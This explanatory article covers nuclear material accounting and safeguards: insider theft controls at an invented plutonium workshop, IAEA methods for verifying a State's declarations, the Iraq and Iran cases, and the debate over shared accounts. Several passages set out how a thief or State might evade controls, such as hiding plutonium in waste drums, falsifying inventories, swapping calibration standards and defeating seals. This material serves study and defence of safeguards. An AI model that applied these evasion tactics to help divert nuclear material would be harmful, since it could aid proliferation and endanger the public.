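Before shipping containers marked "empty", staff check that they are empty, and they check that supposedly non-nuclear items contain no nuclear material. Otherwise a worker could send plutonium out of the plant in a routine shipment. A worker could also hide material in a waste drum and have someone collect it later from a less secure area, so staff measure the drums and restrict access to the measuring instruments. These checks are harder in a spent fuel pool, where all the waste is highly radioactive and a radiation monitor may not distinguish a piece of fuel from other debris. The IAEA recommends that someone who can recognise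 pieces of fuel watch the pool being cleaned.

Radiation portal monitors detect radiation from nuclear material that a person or vehicle is carrying out. A thief could try to block the radiation with metal shielding, so a metal detector beside the monitor is used to find the shielding. The IAEA recommends keeping the alarm threshold secret, because a thief who knew it could work out how much to carry each time without triggering the alarm. Someone also has to stop the person who triggers it.

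Moving radioactive material into the room next to a portal monitor, or installing an X-ray machine nearby, could interfere with the monitor's readings. Repairing the monitor and the cameras in the same area at the same time could leave the exit unwatched. The IAEA recommends reviewing such changes and scheduling repairs with these risks in mind.

### Why accountants, production managers and guards need to be independent

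The IAEA recommends that the accounting manager be independent of the departments that handle, process or store nuclear material, and be able to go directly to the head of the plant. A production manager could press an accountant to explain away a discrepancy in order to keep the plant running, and one who was stealing would have an even stronger reason to do so. Production can interfere with checks even when there is no thief. At THORP, operations managers postponed the camera inspection that would have revealed the leak.

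Accounting staff and guards also need separate systems. Accountants should not have access to alarms and other protection equipment without the security department's permission, and guards should not have access to the accounting records without the accounting department's permission. Anyone with access to both could switch off a portal monitor, carry out a can of nuclear material and delete it from the books. The IAEA also wants protection against the computer system's administrator, who might otherwise be able to change any record.

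Separation has a drawback, because the departments still need each other's information. Guards need to know where the most attractive material is, and accountants investigating a broken seal may need the camera recordings. The IAEA recommends sharing information with people who need it for their work and having the two departments investigate a possible theft together. The arrangement makes it hard for one person to steal material and conceal the theft, but it is weaker against two people colluding from different departments.

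### An invented protracted theft

Suppose the invented workshop processes one batch containing 2 kg of plutonium on each of 200 days a year. A technician samples every batch for the laboratory and secretly fills a second vial with 10 g of plutonium each time. He has 500 g after 50 working days and 2 kg by the end of the year.

| Control | When it could reveal the theft | How the technician might avoid it |
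|---|---|---|
| Two-person rule | Day 1, while he fills the extra vial | His partner looks away or helps him |
| Count of empty vials | Day 1, at the end of the shift | He brings in his own vials |
| Portal monitor and metal detector | Day 1, at the exit | He sends the vial out with the waste |
| Measurement of waste drums | When staff measure the first drum | He spreads the powder over many drums |
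| Trend in the process differences | After about 175 days | He was already stealing when staff set the normal value |
| Annual balance | After the end of the year, with about a one in four chance | Measurement error hides the loss |

The estimate for the trend assumes that the difference between input and output normally has a standard deviation of 40 g per batch. To have a 95% chance of detecting a loss of 10 g per batch, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, staff would have to average the difference over about 175 batches. By then the technician would have taken about 1.75 kg.

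Measuring the waste drums could reveal more. If a drum normally contains 10 g of plutonium, adding a whole vial doubles the reading. The thief could spread the powder more thinly, but if the plant fills 500 drums a year, he still has to put an average of 4 g in each to get all 2 kg out, which raises the typical reading from 10 g to 14 g.

The plant has its best chance of catching the thief on the first day, when detection depends mainly on people following the rules. If the partner who should be watching him habitually looks away, that weakness may last all year. But the partner's failure to watch is an irregularity, and a supervisor who notices it can start an investigation before any measurement shows a loss. Williams and colleagues recommend continuing such an investigation until there is proof that no insider acted maliciously, because even a breach that looks harmless may be someone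 testing whether the plant will respond.

Records become useful again once the plant suspects a theft. Sampling and access logs would show who was present for each batch. The accounts can help the police know how much material to look for, and West notes that they can serve as evidence in court.

### How the United States grades its rules

Applying every control to every gram would be expensive, so regulators require more controls where a theft would do more harm. In the United States, the NRC's requirements for licensed plants (Part 74 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations) depend on the type and amount of material a plant may hold.

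Category I, the strictest, begins at a "formula quantity", which is 5 kg of uranium-235 in high-enriched uranium or 2 kg of plutonium. The NRC's *Acceptable Standard Format and Content for the Fundamental Nuclear Material Control Plan* (2022) gives the limits for Category II. This category covers smaller amounts that still exceed 1 kg of uranium-235 in high-enriched uranium, or 500 g of plutonium or uranium-233, as well as 10 kg or more of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to between 10% and 20%. Less sensitive material falls into Category III.

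The NRC uses a formula to count the materials in a mixture together, because each could be below its own limit. For Category II, it adds the grams of uranium-235 to twice the grams of plutonium and uranium-233, and compares the result with 1,000. A laboratory with 600 g of uranium-235 in high-enriched uranium and 300 g of plutonium has a total of 1,200 and is in Category II, although neither material would put it there alone. The lower limit for plutonium alone is 500 g, one sixteenth of the IAEA's significant quantity. The invented workshop, with more than 120 kg of plutonium, would be well within Category I.

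For Category II plants, the NRC used to prescribe the measures in detail. In 2002 it moved to performance-based requirements, which set out what a plant's system must achieve. The operator writes a plan explaining how it will meet them, and the NRC reviews the plan and inspects the plant. The plan covers inventory schedules, limits on the inventory difference, item checks, seals, and what staff will do if they can't explain a sign of loss. It must also include checks for falsified records that could conceal a theft. Operators can fit the controls to their own process, but the NRC then has to judge whether an unfamiliar arrangement would work.

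### Testing whether the controls work

A plant can test its controls by creating an irregularity on purpose. For example, an assessor might make the seal on a can look broken and see whether staff notice it, report it and follow the correct procedure. The IAEA recommends planning each test, getting approval from the relevant managers and keeping the material under control throughout. It also suggests interviewing workers and watching them do their jobs. A worker who can recite the two-person rule in an interview may still ignore it on a night shift.

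Realistic tests are difficult. The IAEA warns that a test must not give someone a real opportunity to steal. The safest way to prevent this is to tell more people about the test and add supervision, but that makes staff more likely to behave better than usual.

A plant also needs many tests to demonstrate a high detection rate. If staff notice the broken seal in 20 tests out of 20, the plant can be 95% confident only that they would notice at least 86% of such seals. To show a detection rate of 99% with the same confidence, they would have to pass about 300 tests without a failure. That result would apply only to broken seals under the test conditions, and would be little evidence that staff would catch a thief who never breaks a seal.

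The IAEA recommends treating the weaknesses that tests reveal as sensitive information, because a thief could use them. This is sensible, but outsiders then have difficulty comparing plants or checking claims about how well the controls work. Williams and colleagues call control measures the most effective tool against an insider. Their reasoning is sound, since a control can work on the day of a theft and an annual balance can't. But a plant can't judge from this how likely its own staff are to catch the technician with the extra vial.

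## How does the IAEA check a State with the State's own accounts?

A plant manager looking for a thief can get help from employees who want the thief caught, but the IAEA can't count on such help. A government that wants plutonium for a weapon can order the operator to remove it, the accountants to hide the loss, and the national authority to send matching reports to the IAEA. The plant's ledger, the delivery papers and the State's reports would then all agree.

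The IAEA starts from the State's own accounts because nobody else has measured everything in the plant. According to *Integrated International Safeguards Concepts for Fuel Reprocessing* (Hakkila, Gutmacher and colleagues, 1981), an inspector has to establish that the accounting data are valid and complete, and that the material balance closes near enough to zero. The second finding is worthless without the first, because anyone who can invent the data can make the balance close perfectly.

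### From the plant's drawings to the inspector's measurements

The check begins before any nuclear material arrives, when the State sends the IAEA design information covering the plant's layout, processes, storage places and measurement points. Inspectors walk through the plant to compare it with the documents, and return over its lifetime to look for changes. They need to know where material can flow, because a pipe that bypasses a measurement point could carry plutonium out of the area without anyone making a false entry in the accounts.

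Once the plant is running, the State sends three kinds of accounting report for each material balance area.

| Report | Contents | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory change report | Each receipt, shipment or other change, batch by batch | 30 days after the end of the month |
| Physical inventory listing | Each batch found at the physical inventory | Sent with the material balance report |
| Material balance report | Opening inventory, changes, closing inventory and MUF | 30 days after the physical inventory |

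At the plant, inspectors audit the records behind the reports. They trace an entry in the ledger back to the delivery note, the weighing slip and the laboratory result, and check that they all show the same figure. An audit can reveal careless bookkeeping or a clumsy forgery, but not a false weight that the operator has copied into every document, so inspectors also have to measure some of the material.

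The operator gives the inspectors an itemised list before they choose what to measure. It therefore has to state a weight for every can without knowing which ones they will pick. If it could guess the selection, it could falsify the weights of only the other cans.

Inspectors decide how many cans to check with the same sampling formula that plants use to look for stolen containers. Suppose the workshop in the invented MOX plant has 100 cans, each supposed to hold 1.2 kg of plutonium, and the State wants to take 8 kg. If it emptied seven cans, inspectors would need to check 35 to have a 95% chance of picking at least one empty can, but a quick test for the presence of plutonium would be enough. If it took half the contents of 14 cans, inspectors would need to check only 20 for the same chance, but with an instrument that can detect a half-full can. If it took 80 g from every can, inspectors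 could find the loss by checking any one can, provided their measurement was accurate enough to detect that 7% was missing.

The IAEA calls these three possibilities gross, partial and bias defects. Inspectors plan for all of them by testing many items quickly and a few very accurately.

Inspectors can bring their own instruments or use the operator's. An inspector who relies on the operator's scale has to know that nobody has tampered with it. Hakkila and colleagues recommend that inspectors take part in calibrating the operator's instruments, watch the measurements and protect the instruments with their own surveillance devices.

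Seals and cameras preserve continuity of knowledge between visits, so inspectors don't have to remeasure every sealed can or spent fuel assembly. If a seal breaks or a camera fails, they may have to measure the items again.

After the physical inventory, IAEA analysts evaluate the balance. They test whether measurement error could explain the declared MUF, and whether it could explain any differences between the operator's figures and the inspectors'.

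### Two ways to hide a diversion

A State can hide a diversion within measurement error by reporting every measurement honestly and taking less material than the balance can reliably detect. In a large reprocessing plant, that may be many significant quantities. The inspectors would find nothing false in the records, so their only defences are more accurate measurements and evidence from outside the accounts, such as camera recordings.

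The State can also falsify the data. Hakkila and colleagues list three ways to do this: understating what entered an area, overstating what left it, or overstating what is still there. Each lowers the MUF, which is opening inventory plus increases, minus decreases, minus closing inventory. If the State takes 8 kg and overstates its closing inventory by 8 kg, it declares the same MUF as if it had taken nothing.

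The operator then has to keep hiding the missing 8 kg, because it stays on the books for the next period and an inspector might ask to measure it. The operator can take it off the books by overstating a shipment to the next area, but that area's books then include 8 kg that never arrived. Hakkila and colleagues therefore recommend comparing inspection results across areas, since a diversion from a well-guarded area may show up as a discrepancy in a poorly guarded one.

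A careful State would combine the two methods. It could leave some of the loss in the MUF, where it looks like measurement error, and hide the rest with small falsifications.

### The difference statistic D

Inspectors look for this combination with the difference statistic, D. For each part of the balance that they check, they subtract their own value from the operator's, and scale up the average difference from the items they measured to all the items. They then combine the results with the same signs as in the MUF equation:

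D = D(PB) + D(X) − D(Y) − D(PE)

Suppose the operator of the workshop declares a MUF of 1.0 kg, below the alarm threshold of 3.1 kg. The operator's closing inventory lists the 100 cans. An inspector measures 10 of them and finds that the operator's figures average 0.03 kg higher than the inspector's. Over 100 cans, the operator has overstated the inventory by about 3.0 kg.

The inspector found no differences in the other three terms, so they contribute nothing. The closing inventory enters the equation with a minus sign, which makes D equal to −3.0 kg. Subtracting D from the declared MUF gives the MUF that the operator would have had to declare with the inspector's figure for the inventory:

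MUF − D = 1.0 − (−3.0) = 4.0 kg

The result is easy to check. If the workshop really contains 3.0 kg less than the operator claims, then 3.0 kg more is missing.

D has its own errors. Suppose the inspector uses a neutron counter with a random error of 1% and a systematic error of 0.5%, the IAEA's targets for a can of plutonium oxide. The random error is 12 g per can. Averaging over 10 cans reduces it to about 3.8 g, or 0.38 kg when the average is scaled up to 100 cans. The systematic error is the same for every can, so averaging does not reduce it, and it comes to 0.6 kg for 100 cans. If the operator's figure for the whole inventory is also uncertain by 0.6 kg, the standard deviation of D is the square root of 0.38² + 0.6² + 0.6², or about 0.9 kg.

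A D of −3.0 kg is more than three times that, so an honest operator's measurements would produce such a large overstatement less than once in 1,000 inspections. The corrected MUF of 4.0 kg also exceeds its alarm threshold of about 3.2 kg. Both results call for an investigation, but neither proves that the State has diverted anything. The operator may have calibrated its scale badly, or the inspector's counter may be faulty. A third laboratory could analyse samples from the same cans to find out which.

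Measuring all 100 cans would barely reduce the standard deviation, because most of it comes from systematic errors. But measuring only 10 can mislead if the missing material is unevenly spread. If three cans were each short by 1.0 kg and the rest were full, the inspector would have a 73% chance of picking none of the three, in which case D would be close to zero. If the sample included one of them, D would be about −10 kg, more than three times the true amount. Inspectors therefore also run the quick test on more cans.

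### How well the check works

Hakkila and colleagues, at the Los Alamos and Sandia laboratories, calculated the chance that inspectors would detect the loss of 8 kg of plutonium in seven days from the Barnwell reprocessing plant. They assumed a false-alarm rate of 5% and an operator that falsified its data in the way hardest to detect.

| Part of the plant | Testing the inspector's own data for a loss | Also testing the operator's data for falsification |
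|---|---|---|
| Chopping and dissolving fuel | 64% | 56% |
| Chemical separation | 97% | 94% |
| Plutonium storage (9.9 tonnes) | 26% | 21% |

Inspectors lose little by using an operator's unverified figures, at most eight percentage points. But these results assume that the inspectors can measure as accurately as the operator, or can verify and adopt the operator's measurements, and that nobody has interfered with the inspectors' own data.

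The amount in storage matters much more. With 3 tonnes of plutonium in the store instead of 9.9, the 26% chance of detection would rise to 81%, and with 1 tonne to 99%. Hakkila and colleagues therefore recommended storing only as much as the plant needed for its operations. Even in the separation area, a single balance covering a year would give inspectors only a 20% chance of detecting the loss of 8 kg.

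Sensors on the doors, pipes and other openings of the storage area could make up for part of this weakness. Hakkila and colleagues calculated that such sensors would raise an alarm more than 95% of the time if someone removed 8 kg within ten days, but only 19% if the removal took a year. The sensors would also raise a false alarm about once every 100 days. These figures are estimates from models of generic sensors, which engineers had yet to prove.

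Hakkila and colleagues wrote a formula for the combined assurance from accounting, surveillance and other inspection work. The formula multiplies the assurance from accounting by the assurance that the inspectors' accounting data are genuine. A 97% chance of detection therefore falls to less than 49% if the inspectors are only 50% sure their data are genuine. Hakkila and colleagues could not find reliable values for most of the terms, so they used the formula only to show how the parts depend on one another.

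At a uranium fuel plant, the main difficulty is the finished product. Reardon, Mullen and Harms (1981), in *Calculation of Parameters for Inspection Planning and Evaluation*, modelled plants that make 200, 400 or 600 tonnes of fuel a year. At an enrichment of 3%, a significant quantity is 2.5 tonnes of uranium. Inspectors could check the fuel at three stages:

| What inspectors measure | Assumed error | The same error on 200 tonnes, if it lasts all year |
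|---|---|---|
| Finished fuel assemblies | 1% | 2 tonnes |
| Fuel rods | 0.5% | 1 tonne |
| Pellets, before workers load them into rods | 0.1% | 0.2 tonnes |

Pellets are the easiest to measure accurately, but inspectors must still check that the pellets they measured end up in the fuel that leaves the plant. Reardon and colleagues concluded that inspectors could detect missing or empty items at any stage, given enough time for testing. They thought inspectors would probably need extra help, such as surveillance, to detect smaller shortfalls that arose after the pellets went into the rods. When a State combined measurement error with falsification, the chance of detection usually fell short of the 95% goal, except in small plants or with very good measurements.

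Both studies are more than 40 years old, and instruments have improved since. The trade-off in the fuel plant remains, because sealing uranium inside metal tubes makes it harder to measure.

### How quickly the IAEA must notice

A correct finding is of little use if it comes after the State has built a weapon. The IAEA therefore sets timeliness goals, which determine how often and how intensively inspectors must check each kind of material. The goals roughly match the time a State would need to turn the material into weapon components.

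| Material | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|
| Unirradiated direct use material, such as separated plutonium or high-enriched uranium | One month |
| Irradiated direct use material, such as the plutonium in spent fuel | Three months |
| Indirect use material, such as low-enriched uranium | One year |

Plants can't clean out their equipment and count all their nuclear material every month, so inspectors usually verify the full physical inventory once a year. During shorter visits in between, they may check seals, review camera recordings and measure a few items. Intact seals and the recordings let them keep relying on the last full verification.

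A goal of one month is still lenient for plutonium metal, because a well-prepared State could turn the metal into weapon components in seven to ten days, before the next scheduled visit.

### Iraq and the material that nobody declared

The whole procedure tests whether a State's declarations are correct, meaning that the declared material is in the stated places and amounts. Inspectors also need to know whether the declarations are complete, meaning that the State has left nothing out. Balancing the accounts can't show this, because material that never entered the books doesn't produce a MUF.

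Iraq had joined the NPT in 1969, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its declared material, mainly reactor fuel at the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad, and found it all accounted for. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council gave the IAEA much wider powers to search the country. Inspectors discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium, chiefly with huge electromagnets, in buildings that Iraq had not declared. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, the site inspectors had been visiting.

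The declared fuel was still there when inspectors checked it after the war, so the accounts had been correct. But in 1990 Iraq had started a crash programme to extract the high-enriched uranium from that fuel and use it in a weapon. The bombing interrupted the work. Iraq had therefore planned to exploit both weaknesses, the gap between inspections and the limits of what it had to declare.

The IAEA's governing Board responded in 1992 by asking States for design information as soon as they decide to build a plant. Under the earlier rule, known as Code 3.1, they could normally wait until 180 days before the first nuclear material arrived. In 1997 the Board approved the model Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that States can choose to accept. Those that do also tell the IAEA about uranium mines, certain research that uses no nuclear material, the manufacture of centrifuge parts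 and the buildings on nuclear sites. In these States, inspectors can visit more places at short notice and wipe surfaces to collect samples, which may contain microscopic particles from undeclared enrichment.

Even with the Protocol, nobody can calculate a balance for undeclared material, so analysts compare many kinds of information, such as satellite images, equipment purchases and the State's own publications, and look for inconsistencies. In a State without the Protocol, the IAEA normally draws a conclusion only about declared material.

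### Iran: 440.9 kg without a current balance

The IAEA was verifying Iran's enriched uranium when Israel attacked several Iranian nuclear plants on 13 June 2025. The United States bombed three of them on 22 June. The IAEA stopped inspecting when the attacks began and had withdrawn all its inspectors by the end of June.

The last figures appear in the IAEA's report of 4 June 2026, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions*. The IAEA estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, as uranium hexafluoride, the compound that enrichment plants use. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of it. The IAEA worked out the total from Iran's declarations, earlier inspections and the plants' past operating records.

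Iran's 440.9 kg of uranium at 60% enrichment contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. ThePrint reported that this uranium would be enough for ten weapons if enriched further. Iran also had 184.1 kg enriched up to 20%, about 6 tonnes up to 5% and 2.4 tonnes up to 2%, all as uranium hexafluoride.

Inspectors regained some access for a while. In September 2025 the IAEA and Iran signed an agreement in Cairo on how to resume inspections, including at the bombed plants, but in November Iran declared it terminated. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), by late February 2026 inspectors had visited every declared plant that the attacks had not damaged, except one reactor site in early construction that held no nuclear material. They had not entered any of the bombed plants, where the uranium enriched to 60%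 had been.

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and the IAEA stopped all inspections there. Since then inspectors have returned only to the Bushehr nuclear power plant. The plant's fuel is low-enriched and can be counted, so these visits do not help locate the uranium enriched to 60%.

The latest IAEA report is dated 13 November 2026, 17 months after the first attacks. In it, Director General Rafael Grossi wrote that the IAEA was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared material. The report is confidential, but Bloomberg saw it and described it in The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The timeliness goal for high-enriched uranium is one month, and the IAEA had told Iran at the end of July 2025 that verification was overdue.

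Grossi did not conclude that Iran has diverted the uranium. ThePrint reported that in February 2026 the IAEA and Western governments believed most of it was still intact. In June Grossi described a "widespread impression" that it was still at Isfahan, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. Satellite images had shown regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran stored some of the 60% uranium, but an analyst can't tell from an image whether a truck is delivering concrete or removing uranium.

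Another plant at Isfahan makes it hard for the IAEA to check whether Iran's accounts are complete. Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant there on 12 June 2025, the day before the attacks began, and inspectors have never seen it. By June 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where it was or whether it contained nuclear material. In November the IAEA said it was "increasingly concerned" about the plant, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

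### What restoring a balance would take

Iran would first have to tell the IAEA what happened to the material. The IAEA asked for a special report on Iran's high- and low-enriched uranium, and for updated design information on the damaged plants. The two sides would then agree on how inspectors could safely enter damaged and possibly contaminated buildings. Inspectors would find the containers, compare their numbers and seals with the old records, weigh them and measure the uranium's enrichment.

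If the containers are intact, measurement error should not be a serious obstacle. An error of 1% on 265 kg of uranium-235 is about 2.7 kg, so by the 3.3 sigma rule inspectors could reliably detect a loss of about 9 kg, well below the significant quantity of 25 kg.

Damaged containers would be much harder to account for. Suppose that inspectors find 380 kg of the 60% uranium and Iran declares that bombs destroyed the other 60.9 kg. The 60.9 kg contains about 37 kg of uranium-235, roughly one and a half significant quantities. Iran could have obtained its figure by subtraction, so inspectors would need separate evidence, such as the remains of numbered containers and measurements of uranium in the debris. Uranium hexafluoride reacts with moisture in the air and leaves a solid deposit, but collecting and measuring all of that deposit from a collapsed building may be impossible.

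The inspectors would also have to account for the low-enriched uranium. Iran could have enriched some of it to 60% since June 2025, so finding 440.9 kg in the old containers would not show that the country had no more high-enriched uranium.

Diluting the stockpile would not solve this by itself. In June 2026 the American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum that included diluting the enriched uranium inside Iran under IAEA supervision, according to Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), a Persian version of the November report published on an Iranian news site. Three weeks later, President Trump declared the memorandum over. If the plan had gone ahead, inspectors could have confirmed how much uranium Iran diluted, but they would still have needed the opening balance and a search for missing containers to learn whether Iran had handed over everything.

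Iran objects that inspections can't return to normal while it is under threat of attack. Russia and China supported this position at the IAEA Board in November 2026, while the United States, France, Germany and the United Kingdom replied that a State can't suspend its safeguards agreement unilaterally, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*. An Iranian deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, suggested that the IAEA wanted to inspect the bombed plants to find out how well American weapons had worked, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي*. He gave no evidence for this, but a list of the surviving uranium and its locations would help anyone planning another attack, and inspectors can't draw up a balance without that list.

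Grossi has proposed gradual technical steps that could begin before a political settlement. Even if these steps led to accounts that balanced to the kilogram, those accounts would cover only the material and plants that Iran had declared. In February 2021, Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and the IAEA lost access to Iran's centrifuge workshops. Inspectors would therefore also need to trace more than five years of centrifuge production to judge whether Iran has an undeclared enrichment plant.

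## Do theft detection and State verification need different accounts?

At the invented MOX plant, the accounting manager and an IAEA inspector read the same ledger. The manager uses it to check whether an employee has taken plutonium, and the inspector uses it to check whether the government has, possibly with the manager's help. In NSS 25-G, the IAEA recommends that a plant design one accounting system to meet both its safeguards obligations and its security objectives. This is difficult because the two tasks differ in almost every practical respect.

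| | Detecting theft | Verifying a State |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary | An insider or outsider acting against the plant | The State, or an operator acting for it |
| Adversary's resources | Those of one person or a small group | Those of a government with its own nuclear experts |
| Owner of the plant and instruments | The defender | The suspect, apart from equipment that inspectors bring |
| Amount of concern | Grams upwards | One significant quantity (8 kg of plutonium) |
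| Detection time | Seconds to hours, ideally before the thief leaves | One month for separated plutonium, longer for other material |
| Balance areas | Many small ones | A few large ones |
| Secrecy | Staff see only the inventory data they need | The State declares its inventory to inspectors |
| Response to an alarm | Plant staff, guards and police | The IAEA investigates and reports, and governments decide what to do |

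### The suspect owns the building

Johnston and Maerli (2003), in *International vs. Domestic Nuclear Safeguards*, give the strongest case for separation. Johnston led a team at Los Alamos that looked for weaknesses in security devices, and Maerli was a researcher at the Norwegian Institute of International Affairs. They point out that in domestic protection the defender owns the plutonium, the cameras and the walls, whereas in treaty monitoring the suspect owns the plutonium and the walls and can often reach the inspectors' cameras when nobody is watching.

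Staff loyalties also differ between theft and State diversion. A worker who steals plutonium betrays the plant and probably the country, and risks prison or being shot by a guard. When the government is diverting the material, a worker who helps hide it is obeying orders and is unlikely to face any penalty at home.

Johnston and Maerli criticise a proposal to use the existing security fences at Russian nuclear plants to help monitor a treaty. The fences belonged to Russia, the country that inspectors would be monitoring. Guards who would stop a thief's truck would open the gate for one sent by their own ministry. A fence could still help inspectors if they checked it for gaps and put their own monitors at the gates instead of relying on the guards.

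Johnston and Maerli estimate that a State can call on a million to a billion times more people and money than an individual or small group. The gap is smaller in practice, because a government that wants to keep a diversion secret can involve only a few people. But they can include specialists in electronics, encryption and covert entry, and may have years to practise on the inspectors' equipment.

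Johnston and Maerli therefore worry about the IAEA's practice of leaving instruments and calibration standards at the plant between visits, often protected only by seals. Suppose inspectors leave a neutron counter and a plutonium standard in a sealed cabinet at the invented plant. Technicians working for the State open the cabinet without leaving a trace and replace the standard with one that contains 7% less plutonium than its label states. Inspectors who calibrate the counter with the false standard will overstate the plutonium in every can. The State could take 7% of the plutonium from each of the workshop's 100 cans, 8.4 kg in all, and the counter would still show full cans.

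This argument is about who looks after the instrument, not the method of measurement, which works the same way whoever uses it. Johnston and Maerli note that neutron counters, gamma-ray measurements of enrichment and calorimeters all passed from domestic to international use. They accept that some equipment may be useful for both tasks, but reject sharing monitoring equipment to save money.

### Seals designed for one adversary and used against another

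The IAEA adopted two seals that the United States had developed for domestic use, a small metal cup and a design called the T-1. Staff at American national laboratories said engineers had modified the seals first, but Johnston's team examined the modified versions and found only very minor changes. Johnston and Maerli don't describe the changes, so readers can't judge whether they were enough.

The IAEA's *Small device big effect* explains how inspectors use the metal cup seal. They pass a wire around whatever they want to close and join its ends inside a copper and brass cap with unique markings on its inner surfaces. When they return, they check the wire and the container, cut the wire and take the seal to the IAEA's headquarters, where staff verify it. In 2021 the IAEA verified more than 17,000 passive seals, which include metal cup seals.

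A plant could use the same seal hardware as the IAEA, and a container may carry a seal from each. The plant's seal gives inspectors little assurance, because the plant's staff can issue a replacement. To defeat the IAEA's seal, the State would have to copy its markings or open it without leaving a trace.

Defeating a seal undetected may be easier than it sounds. The Belfer Center's *IAEA Releases Guidelines on Nuclear Material Control and Accounting* (2015), by the nuclear security specialist Matthew Bunn, describes how Johnston's team reviewed more than 200 kinds of commercial seal about a decade earlier. The team found that someone with equipment from a hardware store could defeat every one of them, in an average of 2.7 minutes, without being caught by the usual inspection. Expensive seals were generally no harder to defeat than cheap ones. Johnston later told Bunn that seals had improved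 a little. The review covered commercial seals in general, so it does not show how well the IAEA's own seals resist a State. But if a thief needs only a few minutes alone with a seal, a State that has it for months is in a much stronger position.

The IAEA has since developed a new seal that inspectors can check on the spot with a handheld reader. In 2022 it planned to start wider use in 2023 and eventually replace all the metal cups. Enders, Baird and colleagues (2021), in *The Process Of Developing A New Passive Seal For Safeguards Use*, mention quicker results as one advantage of checking seals in the field. The replacement therefore doesn't mean that the IAEA agrees with Johnston and Maerli, although a seal that inspectors can check immediately also gives a State less time to benefit from tampering.

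### Why a security system can supply the State's accounts

Larsen and colleagues, who worked at the IAEA and Oak Ridge National Laboratory, argue for shared accounts. They say a country starting a nuclear programme should build strong domestic accounting and control, because this will also provide most of what it needs for its State system. They add that a system built only to satisfy a safeguards agreement will usually be too weak to protect against theft.

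The IAEA's *INFCIRC/153 (Corrected)*, the model for safeguards agreements, supports the first half of their claim. It lists eight elements of a State system:

- measurements of material received, shipped, lost and in stock
- estimates of measurement error
- reviews of shipper/receiver differences
- physical inventories
- estimates of hold-up and unmeasured losses
- records and reports for each balance area
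- checks that staff are following the procedures
- reports to the IAEA

A plant that only had to guard against theft would need all of these except the last. The idea of combining theft detection and State verification dates back to at least 1980, when the United States and the IAEA held a course in New Mexico on how to build one national system for both (*International training course on nuclear materials accountability for safeguards purposes*). In the same year the NRC issued Part 75, its rules for implementing the American agreement with the IAEA. These are separate from its Part 74 rules for domestic accounting, so American plants can have two sets of obligations even where the same measurements satisfy both.

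The second half of the claim follows because the list doesn't include the two-person rule, limits on who can enter a vault, or a requirement to lock up material. Bunn gives the example of workers who leave potential bomb material out on a table when they go home. This hardly matters for safeguards but could matter a great deal for security.

Suppose staff leave a can holding 1.2 kg of plutonium on a table overnight. If it is still there in the morning, the accounts are correct and a safeguards inspector has nothing to report. Locking the can in the vault might stop a cleaner or night-shift worker from taking it, but it would not stop the government, which can order someone to open the vault. NSS 25-G recommends adding surveillance or physical protection if staff can't lock material up outside working hours. Bunn notes that safeguards inspectors also do not check how many people may enter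 the vault.

Other movements worry an inspector but not a guard. If a truck arrives with genuine papers from the ministry and collects 8 kg of plutonium, the plant's staff have no reason to ask where it will end up. The inspector has to find out, because a government that is diverting material can produce genuine papers.

Lyman gives another argument for sharing. If a State improved its accounts until the IAEA could reliably detect diversion by an operator, the operator would also be better at detecting theft by its own staff. This is true, but the benefit is limited because a balance that can only just detect the loss of 8 kg in a year is still very poor at detecting a theft of 500 g.

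For Lyman, the difficulty is that the IAEA has no formal authority over threats from thieves and terrorists, so it can press for better measurements but can't require a plant to vet people before letting them near plutonium. He regards the division between State and non-State adversaries as increasingly artificial, because a government might help a terrorist group obtain material. Early warning would also be worth less in that case, because other governments can put pressure on a State that they catch diverting plutonium but may be unable to find or persuade a group that has escaped with enough for a bomb.

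### Many small areas or a few large ones

An operator who wants to detect theft divides the plant into many small balance areas. Larsen and colleagues recommend making one person responsible for each area and drawing its boundary so that it doesn't cross that of a process or a guarded zone. If material goes missing, staff then know which area to search and who is responsible for it.

Suppose the invented workshop, with its MUF of 1.8 kg, had separate areas for blending, pressing and loading rods. Their balances might be 2.2 kg, −0.5 kg and 0.1 kg, which add up to 1.8 kg. Investigators would start with blending, although its separate balance would be little better than the whole workshop's at showing whether there was a real loss.

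The IAEA needs to reach a conclusion about the State, not find the missing can or arrest anyone. According to Larsen and colleagues, a few large areas, or even one for the whole site, therefore suit it better. Fewer areas also mean fewer reports. If every area has changes every month, ten areas produce 120 inventory change reports a year, compared with 12 for a single area.

Larsen and colleagues also argue that large areas save inspectors work because they can check a smaller share of a bigger inventory. Large areas certainly reduce paperwork, but how much they reduce sampling depends on the size of the loss inspectors want to detect. Suppose a plant has 1,000 cans, each with 1.2 kg of plutonium, and inspectors want a 95% chance of finding an empty can if 5% of the cans in an area are empty. They would need to check about 45 cans in each of ten areas, or about 450 in all, but only about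 60 if the whole plant were one area. But 5% of the plant's cans would hold 60 kg of plutonium. To detect the loss of only seven cans, or 8.4 kg (about one significant quantity), inspectors would have to check about 350 cans however the plant drew its boundaries.

INFCIRC/153 makes the conflict easier to resolve by allowing the IAEA to combine several of a plant's areas into one for its own accounts. Transfers within the combined area, such as from blending to pressing, then cancel out, and the IAEA needs only the transfers that cross the outer boundary. Small areas can be combined at any time, but a large area's old balance can't be divided later because nobody measured what moved between the rooms. This is a practical reason to design the accounts for security first.

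### Secret from thieves, declared to inspectors

Plants restrict access to details such as which cans contain the most plutonium, where they are and when the next shipment leaves, because this information would help a thief. Inspectors are entitled to much of it, and they need a list of the cans to choose which ones to check.

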